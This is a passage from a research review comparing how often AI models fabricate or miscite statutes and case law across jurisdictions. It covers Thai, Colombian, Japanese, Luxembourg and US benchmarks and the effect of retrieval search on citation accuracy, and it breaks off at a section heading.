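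Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions in July 2025. Scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not drop. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports this as a 14-point drop in accuracy on 50-state surveys, and as evidence that AI does worse on less common jurisdictions. However, only one of the 14 questions was a 50-state survey, and the scores combined accuracy with the quality of sources and presentation. On the 50-state question, one product timed out and another relied on an incomplete secondary source. These are problems with covering many jurisdictions at once, which can happen even if each state's law is well documented, so the figure does not show a penalty for local law.

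### City and county codes

Cities and counties make many of the rules on zoning, housing, noise and business licences. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, collected the codes of 9,239 of them, about 7 million pages. No central registry lists where each code is online. Most are on commercial publishers' websites, which are designed for browsing and are often hard to download from in bulk. Some are scanned documents. Even large cities' codes are scattered across publishers. *What Do City Codes Say About Climate Risk?* (2026) notes that Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco are all missing from Municode, one of the two largest online collections.

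Local law as a whole is therefore not short of text, but there may be very little text about any one rule. A small town's parking rule might appear only once, in the town's code, like most sections of the hypothetical Orchard Act. The wording also varies from place to place, so a model can't safely infer one town's rule from another's.

A model that states a local rule correctly may still be wrong about whether it applies. A state statute can override a city ordinance, or a city's charter may let it set its own rule. Cities also amend their codes piecemeal, which leaves provisions from different periods side by side.

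Neither study tests what models remember about local law, so the claim that models fabricate more of it is only an inference. Peskoff and colleagues left about 7,000 codes out of their public release and will share them only with researchers who sign an agreement. They think testing models' knowledge of local law requires this, presumably because developers might otherwise train on the test material.

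### Regulations and specialist rulebooks

Regulations may be harder for models to cite correctly than statutes because they divide the law into smaller pieces. Hariri and Ho collected statutes from 50 states, which have 1.8 million sections averaging 265 words each. Their regulations, from only 45 states, have 2.2 million sections averaging 122 words. A model therefore has more section numbers to learn and less text connecting each one to its subject. Regulations probably also attract less commentary.

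The answer to a legal question may also be in a statute, a regulation or agency policy. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, regulations or agency policy let people meet the job-search requirement for unemployment benefits by looking for part-time work. STARA missed this rule because it searched only statutes. A model that answered from memory might attribute the rule to the statute, as models did with the 72-hour deadline in the Saudi implementing regulations.

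Models also give outdated answers when the law changes often. Some states set Medicaid limits for parents in dollars, so the limits' value as a percentage of the poverty level changes every year. Each of Feng's models consistently gave an old figure for about a quarter of the states. Old rules also sometimes stay in the legal code. Michigan's still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to claims from before October 2000.

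Financial rulebooks, tax rulings, licensing rules and safety codes often share these features. None of these studies checks models' citations against such a rulebook, so the claim that models fabricate more about specialist regimes also rests on inference. The errors would probably differ from one regime to another:

- The Dubai International Financial Centre has its own commercial laws, courts and financial regulator. A model asked about a company in Dubai could cite a real law of the United Arab Emirates that doesn't apply inside the centre.
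- The US tax authority issues private letter rulings to individual taxpayers, and others generally can't rely on them as precedent. Citing a real ruling could therefore still be a mistake.
- The National Electrical Code, an American safety standard, has a new edition every three years, and states adopt different ones. A model could give the right section number from the wrong edition.

Licensing rules for nurses or electricians vary by state, so models could mix them up as they did the Medicaid limits. But some specialist law may be better documented than ordinary local law, because law firms publish articles to attract banks and large companies that pay for advice. Akarajaradwong et al. and Manrique et al. both found that scores vary between areas of law within one country, so a national average can hide weak areas.

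### Tribes, territories and custom

Hundreds of Native American tribes have their own governments, and many have courts and written codes, but none of these benchmarks covers tribal law. Puerto Rico is in the housing benchmark, and the Labor Department's tables also include the US Virgin Islands, but yes/no questions about a territory can't measure how often a model would invent its statutes. A high fabrication rate is plausible for tribes and territories that publish little online, though this too is an inference.

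Customary law, which some communities pass on by word of mouth, is harder to test because it may have no official text. A model that cites a statute for an unwritten custom has fabricated the citation, even if it describes the custom correctly. A researcher would have to check the description with people who know the custom, and they may disagree.

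## How far stronger models have closed the gap

Most of the evidence for a gap comes from tests of old or less capable models. The three-city study tested models from 2024, Dahl and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Alrajeh tested free and open-weight ones. If fabrication is mainly caused by models being weak, the best systems of late 2026 should rarely invent law, even for a country like Thailand.

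### Thai law from memory

Akarajaradwong and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,670 cases that three of Thailand's high courts decided between 1949 and 2026. They used Claude Opus 5 to select difficult cases in which the court applied at least three provisions, and Claude Fable 5 to extract the facts, the questions and the court's reasoning. Human annotators checked each case against the judgment. The researchers tested 33 models on 500 of the cases, about 30 from each of 17 areas of law. They keep those 500 secret so that developers can't train on them.

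In the closed-book test, a model gets the facts, the questions and the date of the decision. It must give a ruling with reasons and cite the sections that decide the case. The date matters because the law changes. In one benchmark case, a dead woman's sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not list siblings among the heirs. A later amendment added them. A model that has learned only the current text would therefore cite the correct section but wrongly allow the claim.

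Three older models grade the answers from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale for exam essays. A score of 7 or 8 means the right result with good reasoning, and an answer with the wrong result gets at most 4. Separately, the team looks up every cited section in a database of 5,912 Thai laws. A citation counts as invented if the law isn't in the database or has no such section. The table shows some of the closed-book results as of mid-November 2026.

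| Model | Developer | Invented share of cited sections | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0% (0 of 6,157) | 7.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.02% (1 of 4,940) | 7.19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 0.03% (1 of 3,692) | 6.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 0.2% | 5.36 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (open-weight) | Z.ai | 14.9% | 3.08 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (open-weight) | NVIDIA | 37.6% | 1.73 |
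| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (open-weight) | NVIDIA | 53.0% | 1.23 |

The strongest models have almost stopped inventing Thai statutes. They didn't manage this by staying silent, since Claude Fable 5.1 cited about 12 sections per case. Zero errors in 6,157 citations doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. But if the rate were one in 2,000, a run that long without an error would happen only about 5 percent of the time:

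(1 − 1/2,000)<sup>6,157</sup> ≈ 0.046

The true rate is therefore unlikely to be much higher than that, at least for questions like these.

Fable 5.1 invents so few Thai statutes that it could do only slightly better on American or English ones. For this model and this kind of error, any gap between Thailand and better-documented countries has practically closed.

The weakest models make a more basic mistake than those in the three-city study, which nearly always named a real law but got the section or its content wrong. Across all 33 models in the Thai test, 82 percent of the invented citations named a law that isn't on the statute book. Most of these came from two small Nemotron models, which apparently haven't learned even the titles of many Thai statutes.

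Paid models aren't always strong. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 3.49 from memory, slightly below the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash at 3.92. A proprietary version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training still invented 11 percent of its citations.

### What the Thai count leaves out

The near-zero rates cover only invented citations, so a real section cited for a rule it doesn't contain isn't counted as an error. The team looks up only statute sections, so the rates don't cover invented court decisions. It also leaves out ministerial regulations, amending acts and some decrees.

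The questions also favour well-known law. In the full benchmark, the courts cited 3,006 different sections from 298 laws, which is about 3 percent of the sections and 5 percent of the laws in the database. These provisions have all come before a high court, so lawyers have probably written more about them than about the rest.

In the Thai test, a model can also choose which sections to cite, and may stick to those it has learned well. Alrajeh's direct questions in the Saudi test did not allow this, because each required the one article that governs a matter. A model could therefore invent nothing in the Thai test and still get many article numbers wrong in a test like the Saudi one.

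Other results from the benchmark suggest that strong models still choose the wrong sections fairly often. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections cited in each answer with those the court had relied on, using the same formula as *LegalCiteBench* but on a scale from 0 to 1. Answering from memory, the large providers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Only five of the 20 open-weight models scored above 0.16. A relevant citation also lowers the score if the court didn't rely on it.

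Not knowing Thai law is still a large handicap for open-weight models but a fairly small one for the best proprietary models. When the team gave Fable 5.1 the exact sections the court had used, its score rose from 7.40 to 8.04. GPT-6.1 Terra's rose from 5.36 to 6.21, so it lost more points through weak reasoning than through not knowing the statutes. The score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model once it can search, rose from 3.79 to 6.38.

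Two problems could distort the closed-book scores. Although the questions are secret, the judgments are public, so a model may have been trained on the decision it has to predict. Claude models also helped to prepare the cases and grade the answers, which could favour other Claude models. Neither problem has much effect on the count of invented sections, because checking whether a section exists is a simple look-up.

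### Wrong citations to Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues measured the wrong citations that the Thai count leaves out. Students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law, and specialists reviewed them. Fifteen models answered each question once, without search. The best were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the Thai test included successors to all three.

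For 350 of the questions that required a written answer, GPT-5.4 classified each of the models' citations that included a number, such as a law or article number. Of the 5,140 citations, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent were wrong and 1.6 percent were invented.

Stronger models did much better here too. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1 percent for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to 90.3 percent for GPT-5.4. Invented citations were most common in the weakest systems, at 5.8 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite and 4.9 percent for Nemotron. But even GPT-5.4 got about one citation in ten wrong, far above the near-zero rates for invented Thai statutes.

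GPT-5.4's own figure may be less reliable because the model graded its own answers. To check for favouritism, the team had a legal expert, helped by two students, score 323 answers without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5.4 graded more harshly than the humans, and was slightly harsher on its own answers than on other models'. But this check covered the overall quality of the answers. If GPT-5.4 has learned an article's contents incorrectly, it could make the same mistake when it answers and miss it when it grades.

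The human check of the citations supports this. GPT-5.4 and the human team agreed in 91 percent of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. GPT-5.4 never raised a false alarm, so in every disagreement it must have missed a bad citation. The true share of wrong and invented citations is therefore probably somewhat higher than the reported 47 percent.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

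Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best multiple-choice score in the Colombian test, 0.905 out of 1, but only 0.447 for the correctness of its written answers. Part of this drop comes from the way the second score works:

correctness = 0.75 × overlap + 0.25 × similarity

Overlap compares the claims in the model's answer with those in an expert's answer, again using the *LegalCiteBench* formula. Similarity measures how close the two answers are in meaning. A true claim that the expert left out lowers the overlap as much as a false one, so an overlap score of 0.447 doesn't mean the model was wrong 55 percent of the time.

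Many of the answers were still poor. Of the 11,055 written answers from all the models, 39 percent scored below 0.3 and only 6 percent scored above 0.7. A reader could not have picked out the bad ones by how well they addressed the question, because the correlation between relevance and correctness across individual answers was only 0.08.

The models did worst on questions whose answer was a single exact fact. They averaged 0.24 when asked which judge had decided a case and 0.28 when asked whether a rule on a given subject exists, compared with 0.51 when asked to explain the difference between two legal concepts. The mathematical argument about arbitrary facts would predict this pattern.

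### Statutes and precedents in Japan

The Thai and Colombian citation checks mainly concern written law. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada checked both statutes and court precedents in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). They gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o3, all now long out of date. Each model answered every question three times, once with no help, once with sample answers, and once with sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes.

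Law faculty members gave the answers an average of 25.6 marks out of 100, and a score below 25 is an automatic fail in the real exam. A law graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent. A mention counted as fabricated if its name or number didn't match a real source, or if it quoted the source falsely. The models fabricated 14.8 percent of 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9 percent of 441 mentions of precedents.

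The scarcity view could explain this difference. The questions come from compulsory subjects such as civil and criminal law, whose codes are covered at length in textbooks and lecture notes, while most individual judgments get far less attention. Neither country nor language can explain the gap, because the codes and judgments are both Japanese and in the same language. A precedent is also harder to cite, because the model has to produce the right court, date and case number.

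These rates would be higher if all the answers had come from memory. For laws and precedents together, the models fabricated 27 percent of mentions when they had no statutes to read and 15 percent when they did.

The rates also mostly describe o3, which accounted for 539 of the 676 fabrications across all the settings. With no help, o3 earned more marks than GPT-4o, averaging 30 to GPT-4o's 16, but it fabricated 35 percent of its mentions, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. It also cited far more, with about 32 mentions per answer to GPT-4o's five.

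Claude Fable 5.1's results on Thai law show that citing a lot doesn't have to lead to fabrication. But a model that starts citing more before it becomes more reliable can give better answers and also more false citations.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Strongest models tested | Errors counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues, Thailand | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 4, GPT-6.1 | Invented sections | 0 to 53%, by model |
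| Manrique and colleagues, Colombia | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | Invented and wrong citations | 10 to 77%, by model |
| Choi and colleagues, Japan | o3, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | Invented and misquoted sources | 15% for laws, 67% for precedents |

No model appears in more than one of these studies, and each study counts different errors, so the table can't show whether models know Thai law better than Colombian or Japanese law. The results are compatible with the idea that the newest models rarely cite a statute that doesn't exist, while citations still often fail to support the claim, at least in models one or two generations older.

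Even the figures for invented law aren't fully comparable. The worst model in the Colombian study invented under 6 percent of its citations, while the worst in the Thai study invented 53 percent. The Thai study included several very small models, which probably explains much of the difference. The method of checking citations may also matter, since a database look-up catches every nonexistent section, while a model acting as judge might label some of them as wrong rather than invented.

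### Differences between areas of law

In Colombia, the models answered 81 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly in labour law, 80 percent in tax and 79 percent in civil law, but only 71 percent in administrative and procedural law. Administrative law also had the lowest score for written answers, 0.31. The highest, 0.45, was for a group covering competition, consumer protection, data protection and intellectual property. *Mind the Gap* also found administrative law the hardest subject, so models could be weak at it everywhere, perhaps because so much of it is scattered across decrees and resolutions.

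Results from the other two countries don't support this. For Thailand, Akarajaradwong and colleagues report closed-book scores by area of law for 13 open-weight models. The overall average was 2.00 out of 10, and the four administrative areas averaged 1.98. Scores were highest in intellectual property, at 2.31, and lowest in narcotics, at 1.80. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases, the court had applied law that Thailand has since repealed, so knowing current law was little help. In Japan, administrative law had the lowest fabrication rate of the seven subjects, at 15 percent, and criminal procedure had the highest, at 41 percent.

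Some of these differences may come from the questions. Two of Colombia's hardest administrative questions were about a 2014 resolution that the prompt should have included but didn't. The Thai closed-book scores are all so low that a half-point difference between areas may mean little. When all 33 models could search, Thai public employment law was the hardest area and natural resources and licensing the easiest, but they were only 0.75 points apart. Scores depend far more on the model than on the area of Thai law.

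### Whether each new model is better

In an experiment that *Commit or Abstain?* cites, Liu and colleagues tested whether fabrication of American case law declines steadily as models improve. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the team checked in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial database.

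A citation counted as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. For example, one model cited "995 F.2d 348" as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The count leaves out real cases cited for arguments they don't support, so the full error rates would be higher.

The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. A rise that large would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would contain at least one fabrication 94 percent of the time with GPT-3.5, 12 percent with that version of GPT-4o and 49 percent with GPT-5.1.

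The cause of the increase in fabrication after GPT-4o is unclear. One possible explanation is that newer models cite less famous cases. At least 500 later decisions had cited the typical case that GPT-3.5 named, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. But this doesn't explain the increase well, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases of all, and one of them had the lowest fabrication rate.

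The experiment shows that a newer default model can be worse than an older one, even for the best-documented legal system in the world. But GPT-5.1 still fabricated only about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5, and the free default isn't necessarily a company's best model, so the result doesn't show that progress has stopped.

The series ends with GPT-5.1, which is about a year old, and the results for later OpenAI models come from different kinds of tests. GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.2 percent for Thai law is encouraging, but it concerns statutes, and models can do much worse on precedents, as the Japanese results show. GPT-5.6 Sol often got state Medicaid limits wrong in Feng's test, which also involved no case law. Rerunning the 92 requests with GPT-6.1 or a later model would show whether the increase was temporary.

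The Thai results also include two pairs of successive models, and the newer model did not do better from memory in either pair. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.21 points below Fable 5.1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.13 points below V4 Flash. Each model answered only once, so the drops could be chance.

A model's general ability is only a rough guide to its knowledge of a country's law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared how 13 of the models ranked on Thai law, with search allowed, and on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.67 across all 13 but only 0.19 among the top eight, so someone who chose a model for Thai law by its general ranking would avoid the worst ones but might well miss the best. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, was third on the general index and eighth on Thai law.

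### Why these countries can't stand for the smallest

Findings for Thailand, Colombia and Japan may not apply to Tonga, or to a question in Amharic about Ethiopian law. Each of the three countries has more than 50 million people. Spanish and Japanese are among the most common languages online, and Thai, though much less common, has enough text to support several Thai-language models.

The way researchers build benchmarks makes this problem worse. The Thai database holds 394,943 dated texts covering every version of every section. If a country publishes its law too poorly for anyone to build such a database, models have also had little chance to learn that law, so the countries where models are likely to do worst are the hardest to test.

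The Thai results suggest that a strong model can learn a country's law even if that law is less well documented than American law. They can't show how little text is enough. That would require testing the same model on several countries with progressively less law online.

### The missing comparison

Measuring the gap between places for the newest models requires asking the same recent model comparable questions about well-documented and thinly documented law. Apparently, no published study has done this. The three-city study and Alrajeh used suitable questions but older or weaker models. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on the law of China, California and Germany, which all have plenty of legal text. Their questions also cover only contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, which are mainstream subjects in any country.

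The Thai results give an upper bound on the gap for invented statutes, but not for wrong citations or misstated content. A model that never invents a Thai section might still cite the wrong one twice as often as it does for California law.

Running Alrajeh's test on newer models would give a first answer with little work, because scoring it mostly means comparing article numbers. If Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered from memory and got nearly everything right on both laws, that would be strong evidence that better models can learn even a recent, little-discussed statute. If they still did much worse on the Saudi law, that would show a gap in how accurately they cite real law, which the low rate of invented Thai citations doesn't reveal.

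## What changes when the model can search the law

A model that can search can look up a section number instead of remembering it. It still has to find the right text, read it correctly and apply it, but how much it learned about a country's law in training matters less. If fabrication comes mainly from weak models and missing search, a search tool should greatly shrink the gap between countries, though it can only find law that someone has collected.

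### From a question to a cited answer

In one case from the Thai benchmark, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The sister had no spouse, children or living parents, and had named no beneficiary. Suppose the claimant had asked a legal chatbot with a search tool whether she could have the money.

Before anyone can search, the developers have to build an *index*. They gather legal texts, cut them into passages, and label each passage with its source and ideally the dates when it was in force. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, used passages of 600 tokens, while the Thai team indexed each section separately. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved texts.)

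Thin documentation is probably the biggest problem here, because no search can find a rule that is missing from the index. The missing texts are often regulations. Since 2002, Thailand's parliament has passed 1,031 Acts, while its government has issued 4,440 ministerial regulations and 3,299 royal decrees, and even the benchmark's large collection lacks some of these. An index of only Saudi statutes would lack the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, which is set in a regulation.

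Scanned documents cause a different problem. The software that converts them into text could misread a digit and turn Article 15 into Article 16, and the model would then copy the wrong number. Apparently, nobody has measured how often this happens with legal texts.

The system turns the sister's question into a search. *Keyword search* looks for passages that share words with the question and gives rare words more weight. It could miss the right section if she writes "pension" and the term in the Act is "old-age benefit". *Semantic search* uses a second model to convert the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It can match different words for the same thing, but only if the second model works well in the language, which the small search model tested in Tajik did not. Search can be fragile in rich countries too. *CanLegalRAGBench*,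 a test on Canadian case law, reports that retrieval performance is sensitive to design choices.

The system then ranks the passages and gives the model the top few, often ten. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, point out that a passage with similar wording may be legally irrelevant, because the rule comes from another place or time or applies only under special conditions. A search for the sister's rights as an "heir" could easily return the inheritance rules in Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code. Even the Central Labour Court applied those rules and decided that the lump sum passed to the woman's heirs. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because section 77 quater of the Social Security Act has its own list of who gets the money.

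A search can also return foreign law instead of local law. A web search in French about a lease in Luxembourg may return mostly pages about France, and one in English about Saint Lucia may return pages about England. A model could read such a page correctly and still cite the wrong country's law. No published test seems to measure how often this happens.

Finally, the model writes an answer and cites the passages. Magesh and colleagues warn that it may stick to a rule from its training if much more of its training text supports that rule than the one in the passages. This risk is probably greatest for small countries, since most training text about any legal problem concerns larger ones. The model may also misread the passages. In tests by Das and colleagues, partly relevant passages led to incorrect claims far more often than irrelevant ones did.

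A citation copied from a retrieved passage will usually exist, so the errors that remain are mostly wrong citations and misstated content.

### Searching Thai law

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave all 33 models a tool that searched Thai statutes as they stood on the date of each decision. Each search returned ten sections, and a model could search any number of times. Scores rose for 27 models, by 0.21 to 2.60 points out of 10, and fell for six, by 0.08 to 0.31. The table shows eight of the models.

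| Model | Searches per case | Score from memory | Score with search | Score with the court's sections supplied | Invented share of cited sections, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.6 | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.9 | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 0.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10.3 | 3.08 | 4.80 | 5.89 | 1.1% |
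| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 2.9 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 6.7% |
| Pathumma 8B Think | 2.8 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 19.2% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.90 | 23.8% |

Models that used the search tool invented far fewer sections of law. The rate for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which was the highest of any model when answering from memory, fell from 53 percent to 6.7 percent. The rate for a related model, Nemotron 3 Nano, fell from 44 percent to 0.5 percent. All 13 proprietary models were at or near zero.

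The six models that lost points are all small open-weight models. Four of them never called the tool, and 11 to 24 percent of the sections they cited did not exist. OpenThaiGPT's rate was 23.8 percent whether or not it had access to the tool. Of the other two, Typhoon-S searched in about a third of the cases, and Pathumma searched almost three times per case but couldn't use what it found.

A perfect search would probably add little for the five best models, which scored less than 0.4 points lower with search than when they were given the court's sections. Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher with search, 7.68 compared with 7.62, but this may be chance because it answered each case only once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did no worse with search, but every other open-weight model scored 0.48 to 1.61 points lower.

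Although these differences are small, even strong models cited many sections that the court had not relied on. With search, the proprietary models cited 69 to 88 percent of the sections the court had relied on, but those sections made up only 36 to 61 percent of their citations. Some of the extra citations may be wrong, while others may be relevant law that the court didn't need to mention. In answers that cited all the court's sections and an even larger number of others, 78 percent of the extras came from an Act that the court had also relied on.

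Search also narrowed the gap between an expensive model and a cheap one. Without search, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 3.6 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With search, the difference was 1.4 points, and DeepSeek's answers cost about 2 cents per case, compared with $1.16 for Fable's.

### The right section in the wrong version

The Thai search tool hides any text that was not in force on the date of the case. To measure how much this matters, Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 13 open-weight models and all 1,670 cases. They gave each model the sections the court had relied on, once as they stood on the date of the decision and once as they stood on 1 September 2026. A repealed section has no current text, so the model got nothing for it in the second condition.

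The amendment that added siblings came in 2015, a year after the ruling in the sister's case. Under it, the money goes first to full siblings if there is no one from the original list. A model using the older text answers that the sister gets nothing, as the court decided. Using the current text, the same model cites the same section but answers that she is first in line.

| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Points lost by using the current text |
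|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| – only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| – the rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The 0.25-point loss for amended law is an average over two very different groups of amendments. One amendment replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the rule on dividing property after a divorce, and the models did equally well with either text. Another changed a single cross-reference in the Bankruptcy Act, so that good-faith buyers lost their protection in some cases. Amendments like this one lowered scores by 0.45 points on average.

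Even the larger losses look modest on a ten-point scale, partly because reading the current text instead of the correct one seldom changed the models' verdict. In cases involving amended law, models agreed with the court 58 percent of the time when they read the current text and 59 percent when they read the correct one. For repealed law, the figures were 54 and 58 percent. Most of the loss came from worse reasoning for the same verdict.

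Stronger models lost more points because they relied more on the text they were given. Muse Glimmer, which scored highest of the 13 models when given the right text, lost 1.35 points when given repealed law. The experiment didn't include any proprietary models, so the best systems might lose even more.

A test that compares only section numbers would miss nearly all of this, because the citation score fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the cases where the rule had changed.

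When the models had to search for the law, they scored 0.11 points higher on amended law and 0.47 points higher on repealed law with an index of the law in force at the relevant time than with an index of current law. The benefit was smaller than when the researchers supplied the text because the searches often missed the sections the court used. They found those sections 48 percent of the time with the dated index and 40 percent with the current one.

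People with a legal problem today face the opposite danger, which the experiment didn't test. They need the current text of a law, but a poorly maintained collection may hold only the original. The Bodleian Libraries warn of this in online collections of African law. If a Thai collection still had the Social Security Act as it stood before 2015, a sister in the same position today would be told that she had no claim to money the law now gives her.

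### A national code and the GDPR

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares search on a small country's law with search on a well-known regulation. It tests eight systems, each combining keyword or semantic search with one of four models, all now old. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's Civil Code.

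An automatic checker broke each answer into claims, the smallest statements that could be checked separately. An answer counted as a hallucination if at least one of its claims had no support in either the reference answer or the retrieved passages. This definition is broader than fabrication, since an unsupported claim may be true. "Facts found" in the table is the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages supported.

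| System | GDPR: facts found | GDPR: answers with an unsupported claim | Luxembourg: facts found | Luxembourg: answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 30% | 65% | 46% |
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 83% | 20% | 65% | 41% |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 82% | 31% | 91% | 16% |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 86% | 20% | 91% | 8% |
| Semantic, Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 48% | 80% | 32% |
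| Semantic, Mixtral 8x7B | 67% | 22% | 81% | 14% |
| Semantic, GPT-4 | 65% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Semantic, GPT-5 | 65% | 36% | 79% | 22% |

Six of the eight systems did better on Luxembourg's law than on the GDPR, partly because answers about the GDPR were longer and so had more chances to go wrong. But averaged over all eight, 8 percent of the claims about Luxembourg's law were unsupported, compared with 4 percent for the GDPR. That difference comes mostly from two bad results for keyword search with weak models.

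The quality of the search seems to matter more than which law it covers. All eight systems gave fewer answers with an unsupported claim on the law for which the search found more of the facts. This is partly an effect of the measure, because a search that finds less also leaves more claims without support. For Luxembourg, the keyword search found 65 percent of the facts for two models and 91 percent for the other two, although it should find the same passages whichever model reads them. Those runs must have differed in some way, which could explain the two bad results.

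When only claims that contradict the evidence are counted, every system did worse on Luxembourg's law than on the GDPR. However, the checker is very poor at recognizing contradictions. Among claims that a legal expert had also labelled, it was right about one of the about 39 contradictions it flagged for the GDPR and eight of the 33 it flagged for Luxembourg. The expert also found contradictions more often for Luxembourg's law, in 6 percent of 385 claims, compared with 2 percent of 453 for the GDPR. Systems may therefore misstate the national law more often even when they make fewer unsupported claims about it, but this rests on one person's judgment of 31 contradictions.

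A typical false-premise question in the test asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when the GDPR has no such requirement. The main benchmark has only 13 such questions, too few for a reliable rate. But Das and colleagues had a legal expert write 142 new questions for six of the systems. Many more of these contain a false premise, including 26 about the GDPR. The systems made an unsupported claim in 12 to 54 percent of their answers to those 26, and all six did worse on them than on general questions about the GDPR. On false-premise questions about Luxembourg law, the range was 6.5 to 55 percent. Three systems did worse on the GDPR and three did worse on Luxembourg law, so there is no sign that search makes false premises easier to reject for one law than for the other.

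Across all the expert's questions, four of the six systems did worse on the national law, the reverse of the main result. Keyword search with GPT-5 had been the best system for Luxembourg, with unsupported claims in 8 percent of its answers, but it made them in 34 percent of its answers to the new questions. The comparison between the two laws is therefore too unstable to support a general claim that search works worse for national law.

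Luxembourg is also an easy case for a country of about 700,000 people. French is a major language, and the country's Civil Code descends from the French one, so models have seen a lot of text about similar rules. Each index held a single complete law in digital form, so no text was missing and searches could not return foreign law. The benchmark shows that, under those conditions, models can handle a small country's law about as well as the GDPR.

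### Commercial tools for American law

A model can still fabricate law when it searches a very large legal collection. In 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in its research tool. That year, Magesh and colleagues asked that tool and two others more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. Depending on the tool, between 17 and 33 percent of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. GPT-4 without search did worse. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42 percent accurately. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions.

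Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A model might make a similar mistake by applying an outdated Thai statute.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Little later evidence exists beyond Afane and colleagues' test of state unemployment law, in which Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI got middling scores. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking such tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defence and getting a plausible answer that cited a real case for something the court never said.

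Afane and colleagues also report that most known court filings with fabricated citations involved consumer chatbots, not commercial research tools. This is some evidence in favour of the research tools, though it may partly reflect that many more people use chatbots.

### Whether search closes the gap or moves it

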